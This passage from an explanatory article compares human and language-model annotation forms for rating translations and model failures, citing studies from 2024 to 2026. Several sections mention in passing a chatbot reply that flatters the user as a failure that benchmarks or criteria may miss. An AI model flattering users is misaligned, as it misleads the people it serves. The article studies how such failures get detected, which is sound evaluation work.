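
| Error | Severity | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take in" | Minor | Style | −1 |
| "week" | Major | Mistranslation | −5 |
| No warning about an empty stomach | Major | Omission | −5 |
| Total | | | −11 |

**Error Span Annotation (ESA)** combines the other two forms. The rater highlights error spans and chooses their severity but not their type, then sets the slider with the highlighted errors in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024) designed the form so that raters would consider individual errors before settling on a score. Because ESA has no list of error types, raters don't have to learn a taxonomy and can mark failures that a fixed list might omit, but developers don't learn which types of error their system makes.

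The missing warning, like the missing point about wages in the café reply, leaves raters no text to highlight. The MQM and ESA forms in the study by Kocmi and colleagues therefore printed the word "missing" in brackets after each translation, and raters highlighted that word to report an omission. Without it, the leaflet's MQM score would be −6 instead of −11, unless the rater marked the omission on nearby text. Each translation had only one such word, so raters could not easily record two separate omissions.

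The MQM formula also penalises length. If someone duplicates a text that contains two major errors, the score falls from −10 to −20, although the quality hasn't changed. ESA avoids this by using the rater's own score. Raters still weigh errors much as the formula does. Kocmi and colleagues found that error counts best predicted ESA scores when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

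### Crews differ more than forms

Kocmi and colleagues tested both forms on English-to-German translations from the 2023 conference, produced by 12 systems and a human translator. They hired two groups of raters to use ESA and one to use MQM, and compared the results with the original MQM group's marks for WMT. The comparison covers about 2,000 segments, each a sentence or a paragraph.

| Crew | Form | Error spans per segment | Share marked major | Average score |
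|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bilingual raters | ESA | 0.45 | 37% | 81.8 |
| 10 translators | ESA | 1.00 | 32% | 84.5 |
| 10 experienced MQM raters | MQM | 0.53 | 33% | n/a |
| Original WMT crew | MQM | 3.37 | 33% | n/a |

The first ESA crew and the new MQM crew marked nearly the same number of errors, even though they used different forms. Counts differed much more between crews that used the same form, by a factor of more than two for ESA and more than six for MQM. All the crews rated the same translations, but someone who compared 0.53 errors per segment in one evaluation with 3.37 in another could conclude that the translations had become far worse.

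Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two MQM counts mainly to differences between the crews, but the original crew also used different software and saw the documents in a different order. No crew used both forms, so the form could have a sizeable effect that differences between the crews cancelled out.

The second ESA group marked more than twice as many errors as the first but gave higher scores on average, so marking more errors didn't mean judging the translations more harshly either.

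Major errors made up a third of the marks in both MQM crews, so the new crew recorded about one-sixth as many major errors as the original crew, and about one-sixth as many minor ones, assuming both understood "major" in the same way. The new crew might have ignored trivial errors, but that wouldn't explain the difference in major ones. The original crew had also marked most of what the new crews marked. Its spans overlapped with 93% of the ESA spans, whereas the ESA spans overlapped with only 29% of the original crew's. A single shared character counted as an overlap, so these figures are generous, but they suggest that the new crews recorded a small part of the same errors rather than a different set.

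The counts don't identify which types of error the new crews left out. If one crew passed over omissions and another passed over wrong terminology, both could report 0.5 errors per segment. ESA doesn't record error types, so its data wouldn't reveal the difference. MQM does record them, but its labels are unstable. When raters from the new MQM crew judged the same translations again two months later, only 29% of error spans overlapped at all between the two rounds, and 19% overlapped and had the same category.

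Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. MQM raters marked 76% of these errors and ESA raters marked 56%. But ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the undamaged one in 86% of cases, so they had probably noticed some planted errors without marking them. Some of those lower scores will have been due to chance, since people don't score the same text identically twice. Still, raters who can lower the score with a slider have less reason to highlight every error.

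Survey respondents tend to say yes less often when each yes leads to further questions. MQM requires one more answer per error than ESA, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM raters skipped minor errors to save time. The raw counts don't support this, since the new MQM crew marked slightly more errors than the first ESA crew. But the MQM raters were experienced in the method and earned twice as much per hour, which may have offset the effect of the extra work.

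Despite these differences, both forms are useful for ranking systems. The ESA scores and the new MQM scores each ordered 94.9% of the 78 system pairs the same way as the original MQM scores. A typical rater took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Conference organizers who only want to know which system is best lose little by using ESA, but developers who want to know what to repair need the missing errors and their types.

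### Language models on the same form

Language models also differ widely when they fill in the same form. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. Four language models then marked the same questions using the same MQM labels. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the professionals' error spans, Mistral-Large 17%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and LLaMA-4 8%. Only one professional worked on each language, so some of the disagreements may be due to the professionals' mistakes.

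Raters also sometimes blamed the translator when a faithful translation kept something odd from the English question. Such passages accounted for 6% of GPT-5.2's marks, 8% of the professionals' and 14% of Mistral-Large's.

Human raters are not very consistent with one another. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human MQM marks on the 2023 translations and found a span-overlap F1 of at most 0.51. Four language models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the human marks. One model matched the level of agreement between people on mistranslations, and another matched it on grammar. On a second set of longer texts, the models fell further behind people on the rarer categories. A team that replaces human raters with a language model could therefore get similar records of common errors but worse records of rare ones.

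Inconsistent marks also make poor training data. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere that can also detect errors, and reports that training the detector only on human marks made it barely better than the baseline, possibly because the marks were inconsistent. The developers used marks from a strong language model instead. These marks are more consistent, but the detector may also learn to miss the same errors as that language model.

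### Marking errors without naming them

ESA raters don't name error types, but someone else can add them later. Popović (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, did this for errors that 15 students and researchers had highlighted in Croatian and Serbian translations of English user reviews. In one task, they saw the original and highlighted whatever changed its meaning. In another, they saw only the translation and highlighted whatever was hard to understand.

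Popović started without a list of error types and named the causes of errors as they came up, ending with 26. Some were standard types, such as mistranslation and word order. Others, such as a badly translated negation, could affect a whole sentence and involve several standard types. Raters using a standard list would have had to split such a problem between labels or choose one label that covered only part of it.

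The open form also collected many marks that were hard to use. About 25% of the words raters highlighted for meaning, and 38% of those they highlighted for comprehension, fitted none of the 26 causes. Popović attributes these to raters' personal taste and to their highlighting more words than were wrong.

Popović measured agreement between two raters as

overlap = 2 × (words both marked) / (words A marked + words B marked)

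| Cause of error | Meaning, original visible | Comprehension, original hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All marked words | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| Omission | 34.7% | 20.1% |
| Word order | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| Negation | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| Untranslated word | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| Mistranslation | 83.6% | 77.8% |
| Invented text | 85.7% | 0% |

When raters could see the original, they agreed less about omissions than about any other named cause, partly because they recorded the same omission differently. When a translation left out most of "if they can be actresses everybody can!", one rater inserted five omission marks and another inserted one. Both had seen the gap, but the overlap for those marks alone is 2 × 1 / (5 + 1), or 33%. Other raters highlighted the correct words on either side of a gap. Popović recommends telling raters exactly how to mark omissions, which should improve agreement even if they read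 no more carefully.

For invented text, the important difference between the forms was probably whether raters could see the source text. Without it, one rater found the invented passages perfectly understandable, and they may well have been. Such passages were rare in these translations, so the 0% is not a reliable estimate.

Popović also looked at an 11-sentence German dataset whose creators had told raters not to mark omissions or word-order errors, because their method of training a translation system couldn't use them. Some raters marked word-order errors anyway, and some highlighted correct words next to an omission. The dataset is too small to show how common this is, but it shows how excluding a type of error from a form can produce false reports elsewhere, as raters look for a way to record what they noticed.

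### Errors that software marks first

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, and software can do some of this work. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 highlight likely errors in the same English-to-German translations before professional translators opened them. The translators could delete, move or add marks and change severities before setting the score themselves. The researchers chose software that tends to mark too much, reasoning that deleting a false mark is quicker than finding a missed error.

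| | ESA | ESA with pre-marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share marked major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged text scored lower than undamaged | 86% | 76% |

The software alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, close to the final count. The planted errors were again random words, and the researchers made sure the software left them unmarked, so raters who found them must have read beyond the highlighted text.

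It is uncertain whether pre-marking errors helped raters find more of the planted ones, because a different crew worked without the pre-marking. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM crew, also unassisted, marked 76% of the planted errors, so the assisted crew's 71% is within the range of unassisted crews. Assisted raters were also less likely to score the damaged text lower, which suggests the opposite effect.

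The increase in error spans also depends on which crew is used for comparison. Zouhar and colleagues compare their professional translators with the bilingual crew that marked 0.45 errors per segment, and by that comparison pre-marking more than tripled the count. Kocmi and colleagues' other ESA crew, made up of translators, marked 1.00 per segment without assistance. Compared with that crew, pre-marking raised the count by about 60%.

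The choice of crew explains the lower average score less easily, since both unassisted ESA crews gave scores above 81. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the highlighted errors drew attention to what was wrong with each translation. The translations hadn't changed, so a developer who started pre-marking errors between two versions of a system could mistake this effect for a decline in quality.

Raters who start from the same marks also agree more. The correlation between two raters' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with pre-marked errors. Better judgement may explain part of this increase, but raters who see the same suggestions can also make the same mistakes, as with the suggested emissions figures.

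The software may also be biased towards some translation systems. The software was GPT-4, and both its marks and the assisted raters' scores ranked a system built on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a weakness of their method and suggest using two different language models to mark the errors. They also advise against using assisted ratings to evaluate error-detection software, because software similar to that which made the suggestions would have an advantage.

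### A second pass over earlier marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google tested what raters do with error marks from different sources. Professional translators who regularly use MQM received news translations that already had a full set of marks. The marks came from the same rater's earlier work, another rater, or one of two error-detection programs, and the raters did not know which.

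| Source of earlier marks | Translation | Deleted | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | Chinese to English | 10.9% | 7.8% | 30.1% |
| | English to German | 10.2% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| Another rater | Chinese to English | 25.3% | 12.8% | 59.2% |
| | English to German | 20.9% | 11.7% | 54.6% |
| Software | Chinese to English | 28.7% | 23.3% | 173.8% |
| | English to German | 24.9% | 27.6% | 202.1% |

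When raters reviewed their own work, they deleted about a tenth of their earlier marks and added three to four times as many as they deleted. After the second pass, between a quarter and a third of the marks were new. The form, the rater and the translation were the same, so an experienced professional's first pass evidently leaves out a good deal that the same person would mark on a second.

Riley and colleagues conclude that a second pass helps mainly because raters find errors they missed the first time. Raters may have added some marks because they changed their minds or felt that a review ought to produce something. But the marks of two separate groups agreed more after both had made a second pass, which would be unlikely if the additions were mostly arbitrary.

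The researchers also planted false marks in one document for each language pair by labelling random words as major errors. They chose words that none of the three original raters had marked. On average, raters left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 24.8% in the English-to-German one. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few raters accepted many more than the rest. One English-to-German rater kept 78.8%. The main problem is a few raters who hardly check the marks, but a developer who looks only at the average might conclude that all raters are slightly too trusting.

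### Text that raters leave unmarked

In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the segments, and raters added none in 88% of those. GPT-4 may have missed very little, or the raters may have trusted it and stopped looking. Zouhar and colleagues favour the first explanation, and calculate that a conference could skip the segments where GPT-4 finds no errors, save almost a quarter of its budget and change the order of only one pair of systems.

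That calculation doesn't settle the question, because raters who trusted the software completely would also leave these segments blank. The 88% is also not very high. The raters who worked without assistance marked 0.45 errors per segment, so they must have left at least 55% of all segments unmarked, and presumably more of the easy ones. The original WMT raters found errors in about 69% of segments. A more direct test would be to count the errors they marked in the segments where GPT-4 found none.

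Some evidence suggests that raters didn't simply trust the software. They edited its marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become more trusting with practice, though they could have trusted it too much from the start. They also accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after one, which suggests that an obvious miss made them more suspicious. They found 71% of the planted errors, so they read at least some of the unmarked text. However, random words such as "squirrels" in a sentence about a meeting are much easier to notice than a plausible mistranslation.

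The results from Riley and colleagues provide a rough test, with real errors, of whether raters trusted the software too much. If they did, raters who started from its marks should have ended up with far fewer errors than raters who worked without earlier marks. Those without marks found about 270 errors for every 100 that the software marked. Those who started from the marks had, after deletions and additions, about 245 for Chinese to English (100 − 28.7 + 173.8) and 277 for English to German (100 − 24.9 + 202.1). These totals mix averages calculated in different ways, but they suggest that the raters searched the unmarked text about as thoroughly as they would have without help.

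This may not apply to less experienced raters, or to software that marks more errors. Riley and colleagues' raters found nearly three times as many errors as the software, so they could quickly see that its marks were incomplete. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 marked more errors than either group of unassisted ESA raters, and the raters it assisted may have assumed that most errors had already been found.

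Software that scores translations can miss an entire kind of failure. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) prepared translations for the 2026 conference using three programs that score a translation without comparing it to a human one. In about 145 of 3,277 documents, the translation their first selection method chose was in the wrong language. This happened in 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, and nearly all of those were in Russian. The programs had given fluent Russian better scores than correct Kazakh. A clean result from software therefore isn't good evidence that a text has no errors, even errors that a rater who knew the language would notice at once.

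### Forms at the 2025 and 2026 conferences

For the 2025 conference, people rated translations on the ESA form. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which raters would see several translations of the same text together, with the surrounding document.

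In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this layout with professional translators, who rated nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese. The researchers varied how many translations appeared on the screen at once. The last column in the table is the average of their published scores for the ten translations.

| Translations on screen | Error spans per segment | Time per segment | Average score |
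|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 77.8 seconds | 72.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 55.4 seconds | 79.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 53.7 seconds | 76.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 59.3 seconds | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and reduced the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17. Raters marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, although the researchers argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps raters find it in the others, which should have raised the count. Two explanations are compatible with both the lower count and the better agreement. Seeing the same wording in three translations may have convinced raters that it was acceptable, in which case the lower count is more accurate, or raters may have examined each translation less carefully because there was more to read.

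The layout also affected how the human translation compared with the machine translations. It scored 4.9 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro when raters saw one translation at a time, but only 1.4 points below when they saw four. Showing raters more text at once also favoured the human translator in the experiment with news articles, though the difference here may be partly noise. A translation scored only about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen.

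In a smaller trial, the researchers showed one translation at a time and changed only the instructions, tutorial and scoring scale. The number of error spans marked per segment rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Raters in the main experiment marked 1.9 per segment with the same new materials, although they also rated a different mix of systems. The choice of raters may again have affected the number of errors marked more than the form did.

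The new instructions also covered some failures that earlier ones had left to raters' judgement. If a translation was in the wrong language, for example, raters had to highlight all of it as one major error and give it a score of 0. Under the MQM formula, that error would subtract 5 points, the same as writing "week" for "day" in the medicine leaflet. Counting only error spans would therefore greatly understate how bad such a translation is.

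The 2026 conference introduced instructions for translating each text, such as to use a formal tone or certain terms, and the organisers counted ignoring them as a translation error. A rater using ESA can mark such an error without a label, but the record won't distinguish it from an ordinary mistranslation. Someone would have to classify the marked spans afterwards, as Popović did, to find out how often systems ignored instructions.

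WMT (2026) also treats the human error spans as the correct answers in a separate contest for error-detection programs. The contest therefore penalises a program for a false alarm when it finds an error that the raters overlooked.

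## Fixed failure categories applied to language models

Translation raters can mark several errors in one text and label each by type. In studies of why language models fail, researchers often allow only one label per answer, so an answer that fits two categories counts towards only one.

### One failure in two categories

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had twelve language models solve school maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the twelve, then compared each answer with the correct one and searched it for named kinds of failure, quoting evidence for each or writing "none". In "compositional collapse", a model notices a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads through the rest. A third category, broken formatting, applied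 to only one set of problems and hardly affects the results, and a residual category covered whatever was left.

The rater searched for each category separately, so it could find evidence for several in the same answer. A program then gave each failure one label, the first category in a fixed order that had any evidence.

Suppose a model is asked what five hours of bicycle hire cost at £4 an hour for the first three hours and £3 an hour after that. It writes that the rate falls to £3 after three hours and that the first three hours cost £12, but then charges the last two hours at £4 each and answers £20 instead of £18. This is a collapse, because the model mentioned the lower rate and then ignored it, and also drift, because the first steps were right and a later one was wrong. The program records the first category that matches, so the same evidence from the rater is recorded as collapse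 or drift depending on which the program checks first.

Of the 1,546 failures in the study, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of these the two categories were collapse and drift. Beesetty tried all six orders that could make a difference. Collapse accounted for anything from 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, and drift for anything from 14.9% to 64.7%. For every 100 failures, these figures imply roughly the following:

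| Evidence found | Failures | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | 15 | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 50 | Collapse | Drift |
| Neither | 9 | Residual | Residual |

Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was put first, and drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was put first. The definitions make much of the overlap between the two categories likely, since a model that identifies part of a problem and later drops it has usually taken some correct steps by then.

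Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Beesetty can't tell whether its mistakes were easier to classify or whether it resolved doubtful cases differently when rating its own answers.

Overlap was also more common among weak models, affecting 62.6% of failures by the four models that solved fewer than 10% of the problems and 38.7% of failures by the other eight. Giving each failure only one label therefore leaves out more information about the weak models.

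In this study, the rater noticed both kinds of failure, but the program then reduced them to one label. Reporting each category separately avoids losing this information. The share of failures with any evidence of collapse ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models, regardless of the order. If a form asks the rater to choose the single best label, the rater has to make the same choice without a written rule, and nobody can rerun the results in a different order to see how much the order mattered.

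### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

Even the separate figures for collapse are useful only if the rater can recognise it. Beesetty asked eleven native speakers, one per language, to check 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the model rater, Claude Sonnet 5, about which were correct. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also said whether collapse had occurred, meaning that the answering model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Here their agreement with Claude was barely better than chance. Claude found collapse in 66.2% of these failures and the native speakers in 36.6%.

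Either the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or one side was applying it unusually. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 failures.

| Comparison | Answers compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First human round and model rater, on whether the answer was correct | 178 | 0.932 |
| First human round and model rater, on collapse | 142 | 0.093 |
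| First and second human rounds, on collapse | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second human round and model rater, on collapse, original instructions | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second human round and model rater, on collapse, humans' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

The two human rounds agreed fairly well, so people could apply the category. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions written for people, word for word. Its agreement with the second human round on the same 106 failures rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the agreement between people. Reiter and colleagues had found that language models were similarly sensitive to the form when labelling tweets.

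The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original definition covered details that a model had "noticed or invented", while the humans' version covered only noticed ones. Under the original instructions, the rater also had to look for evidence of every failure type in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some, whereas people answered one yes-or-no question. Only the humans' version included a worked example. Finally, the original instructions told the rater to judge each answer against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

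People in both rounds saw the same worked example, so they may have agreed partly because they learned the same narrow reading of the category from it.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions, for which the form had no category. One English problem says that a man's puppies have spots, which makes the correct share of spotted puppies 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, so a careful reader of either would answer 11%, as the models did in Bengali. Two problems had this fault, which affected 32 failures. The model rater labelled 27 of these as collapse, while human raters labelled 4 in one round and 8 in the other. One second-round reviewer added an unrequested note that the question didn't mention spots.

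The model rater had thus misclassified a fault in the test as a fault in the models being tested. In the full sample, it reported collapse 1.81 times as often as people did. Excluding the set of problems that included these two lowered the ratio to 1.17. Beesetty found the fault by reading the items on which people and the model rater disagreed most.

Raters in both rounds could also say they were unsure. Nobody did so in the first round's 179 judgements, but raters in the second round did so for 21 of 142 failures. Beesetty doesn't know whether the people or their instructions caused the difference. As with "don't know" answers in surveys, how often people choose such an option is a poor guide to how many cases were doubtful.

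### Whether a ready-made list is complete

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested whether their list of error categories left anything out. They studied language models that search code for security flaws, such as using memory after the program has released it. Their eight categories include overlooking a variable, making unsupported assumptions about code the model hasn't seen, inventing a path through the program, and giving a verdict that contradicts the reasoning.

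Six models analysed code and set out their reasoning in structured records. Three other models, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, read 3,000 of these records and described any flaws in their own words, without seeing Hu and colleagues' eight categories. These raters produced 324 labels and used them 41,365 times. Hu and colleagues matched 313 of the labels to their categories. The raters used the other 11 labels only 21 times, for formatting slips such as misnumbered steps and for details of particular functions.

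This is reasonable evidence that the list isn't missing a large category of problems that these three raters often report, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. The researchers matched the labels to the categories after collecting the labels, and broad categories make that easy. For example, almost any doubtful statement could count as an unsupported assumption, even if the rater who flagged it would have given it a separate category.

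The records also limited what the raters could find. Each record had fields for variables, memory operations, paths and verdicts, and Hu and colleagues had derived the categories from the same scheme. A fault with no matching field, such as exaggerating the danger of a security flaw, would seldom appear in a record.

Finally, the raters could report only the failures they detected, and their reports differed greatly. By the published counts, DeepSeek-V3 reported 2,205 verdicts that contradicted the reasoning, and GPT-4.1 reported 152. (According to the paper's text, Mistral Large reported most of these, so the columns may be mislabelled.) All of these reports fit the list, but at least one of the raters must have missed many contradictions or reported many that didn't exist.

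Hu and colleagues dismiss the one-off labels as noise because they define a failure category as a recurring pattern. That definition is sensible for a list meant to count common failures, but it also means this kind of test would exclude a rare failure, however serious.

### The same reasoning with and without the list

In another part of the study, the same three models rated reasoning that the tested models had written as ordinary prose. They rated it once with a general request to judge it and once with instructions to go through the eight categories. This is close to a split-form experiment, but it adds the whole list at once. The table gives the share of cases in which each rater reported each kind of failure, without and with the list.

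| Kind of failure | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 4% → 29% | 4% → 64% | 4% → 51% |
| Invented paths through the code | 3% → 11% | 3% → 70% | 3% → 66% |
| Missing steps | 10% → 76% | 10% → 76% | 11% → 97% |
| Wrong changes to the state of memory | 5% → 13% | 5% → 49% | 6% → 66% |
| Verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 2% |

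The list greatly increased what the raters reported. They also agreed closely without it, and much less closely with it.

Nobody established how many of these failures were real. Hu and colleagues think raters missed most errors when given the general request and reported too many failures when given the list. A separate test with planted errors supports their worry about false alarms, though all its raters had the list and read structured records instead of prose. Mistral Large caught nearly all of the planted errors in most categories, but it also wrongly reported one category of error in up to 26% of the records that contained a different kind. GPT-4.1 missed many more planted errors but raised fewer false alarms. The list probably helped raters notice failures they would have missed and made some of them quicker to call something a failure.

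### Categories built from the errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ErrorMap, a method that starts without any categories. It takes answers that a benchmark has scored as wrong. A language model lists what a correct answer would need, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes its own short title for the first major error. The model then groups these titles into categories, revises the categories as it reads more titles, and finally assigns each failure to one of them.

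Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. The most common category, "missing required element", covers omissions such as leaving out part of what the user asked for. It accounted for 15.6% of failures and appeared in 82 of the 83 models. Misreading the task came second, at 11.5%. The researchers searched earlier taxonomies and found little about omissions outside research on information retrieval, so building the list from errors revealed a common problem that was mostly missing from ready-made lists.

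They report that the list covers 95.2% of the failures. That figure has some of the same weaknesses as Hu and colleagues' coverage test. A language model created the categories and then classified each failure as fitting them or not. The instructions for building the list banned vague categories such as "other" and let the model ignore ambiguous cases. The instructions for sorting did allow "other", but the paper's text counts one failure in that category, while a table gives 0.8% of failures, or about 56. Either figure is small, but people in the fault tree experiments also put little under "all other problems", even when half the causes were missing. This study doesn't test whether language models underuse a residual category in the same way.

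Comparing ErrorMap with human classification raises the same doubt. The MMLU-Pro paper, which introduced a test of knowledge and reasoning, classified GPT-4o's errors by hand and put 10% of them under "other". ErrorMap produced five categories for the same test, with a similar distribution but no "other". It may have correctly classified the failures that people couldn't, or it may have assigned them to the nearest label.

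To check how accurately ErrorMap sorted the failures, the researchers showed another language model each failure with two labels, the assigned one and one picked at random from the rest of the list. The model chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This is an easy test because a random label is usually implausible. In the bicycle example, "drift" clearly fits better than "broken formatting", but random pairs seldom include the difficult choice between "drift" and "collapse".

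ErrorMap also gives each failure a single label, which describes the first major error in the answer. This rule is clearer than an arbitrary order of categories. It helps when an answer contains several separate mistakes, but not when one mistake fits two categories, as in the bicycle example.

ErrorMap also starts only from failures, so it leaves out replies that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning. Hu and colleagues found errors about as often in the reasoning behind correct verdicts as in the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Likewise, if a benchmark checks only the sum in the café reply, a version with the right sum and the same flattery would count as a success, and ErrorMap could not create a category for flattery.

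### Criteria that change during grading

People who build products on language models often need task-specific criteria that a general taxonomy may not contain. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write such criteria. All nine had experience building products with language models and had answered a Twitter post about checking automatic evaluators.

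The practitioners evaluated 100 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. The model had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not treat hashtags as names. The EvalGen tool used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the practitioners could edit, delete or add to. They then marked outputs as good or bad while the tool wrote automatic checks for each criterion and looked for the ones that best matched their marks. They had up to 40 minutes per session for this work.

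Most practitioners chose their criteria before grading anything, but the criteria didn't stay fixed. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they saw two kinds. Some practitioners wanted to add a criterion when they met a new type of bad output. Others changed what an existing criterion meant. For example, two practitioners required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often outputs broke it, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

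Hashtags caused similar trouble. When a tweet contained "#Nike", some outputs listed "Nike" without the symbol. One practitioner thought this broke the rule against hashtags, while another thought it was fine. The practitioners had not needed to decide until they saw an example, and one of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In one kind of drift, the evaluator notices a failure but has no criterion to label it with, while in the other, the evaluator loosens a criterion and no longer judges the same output to be a failure. Outputs graded early and late in the same session are then judged by different standards, so a count that combines them is hard to interpret. One practitioner knowingly gave outputs bad marks that they didn't deserve in order to stay consistent with earlier marks.

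Eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. The two who graded some outputs first also found that useful, and another regretted not doing so. A draft list and an early look at the outputs both seem to help, but EvalGen made it awkward to use them together because people could not add a criterion while grading.

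Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the practitioners were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its criteria without grading, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the task for longer.

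### New criteria and the outputs that prompted them

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), a later study, separated the two stages more clearly. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, as did five language models. All first wrote criteria from the task alone, then read three outputs by different models and revised their criteria or added new ones.

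The table gives some of the nutrition results, as the average number of criteria each group wrote on each theme. The second-stage figures include only new or revised criteria, so a lower number doesn't mean that people abandoned their earlier ones.

| Theme | Dietitians, before → after seeing outputs | Clients, before → after | Language models, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
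| Easy to understand | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about clarity until they had seen real outputs, and then wrote more about it than about any other theme in the table. The clients wrote no criteria about the diet's safety at either stage. The averages are rough because each group had only five people, but they suggest that a list written by one kind of person can omit a theme that matters to another.

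Experts and clients often added criteria because something in the outputs was wrong or missing. One dietitian added a criterion banning the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. The language models mostly wrote criteria that described what the outputs already contained. One model-written criterion required an explanation of the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. Criteria written this way could turn a fault in the outputs into a requirement.

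People also did this to some extent. After they saw the outputs, the criteria from all three groups became more similar, and often concerned features the outputs shared, such as headings and bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether criteria drift is partly overfitting, with people fitting their criteria too closely to the few outputs they saw. They worry more about this with experts, who had already set out detailed standards and might move away from them because of the outputs.

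The objection is stronger for some changes than for others. A ban on a harmful diet would be useful for any future output, even though one output prompted it. A demand for a bulleted list may only reflect the layout of a good answer in the sample. The practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. Everyone in the later study read the same three outputs for each task, so the results can't show whether another sample would have led to the same criteria.

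*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from the data to avoid the problem of writing them in advance. Its tool, Attune, scores records such as essays or descriptions of patients. A language model compares pairs of records and gives reasons for preferring one to the other. Attune then merges these reasons into a list of criteria, which people can edit.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. After that first check, they rarely changed the criteria and spent most of their remaining time correcting scores and rules.

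This seems to conflict with the finding that criteria keep changing. Criteria drawn from the whole set of records may need fewer changes than criteria written from a task description. However, experts who changed their minds could also change a record's score, which wouldn't count as editing the criteria. They may also have accepted the list because it looked professional.

Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that appear in the records, and that its list may be incomplete. Pairwise comparison can also miss qualities that all the records share. If every chatbot reply in a sample flattered the user to the same degree, flattery wouldn't affect the model's comparisons and probably wouldn't become a criterion. An expert who wrote criteria without seeing the replies might well think of it.

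### Omissions in claim-by-claim checking

Some forms leave out a type of failure because of the unit they ask raters to check. To evaluate a summary, researchers often split it into separate claims and check each one against the original text:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

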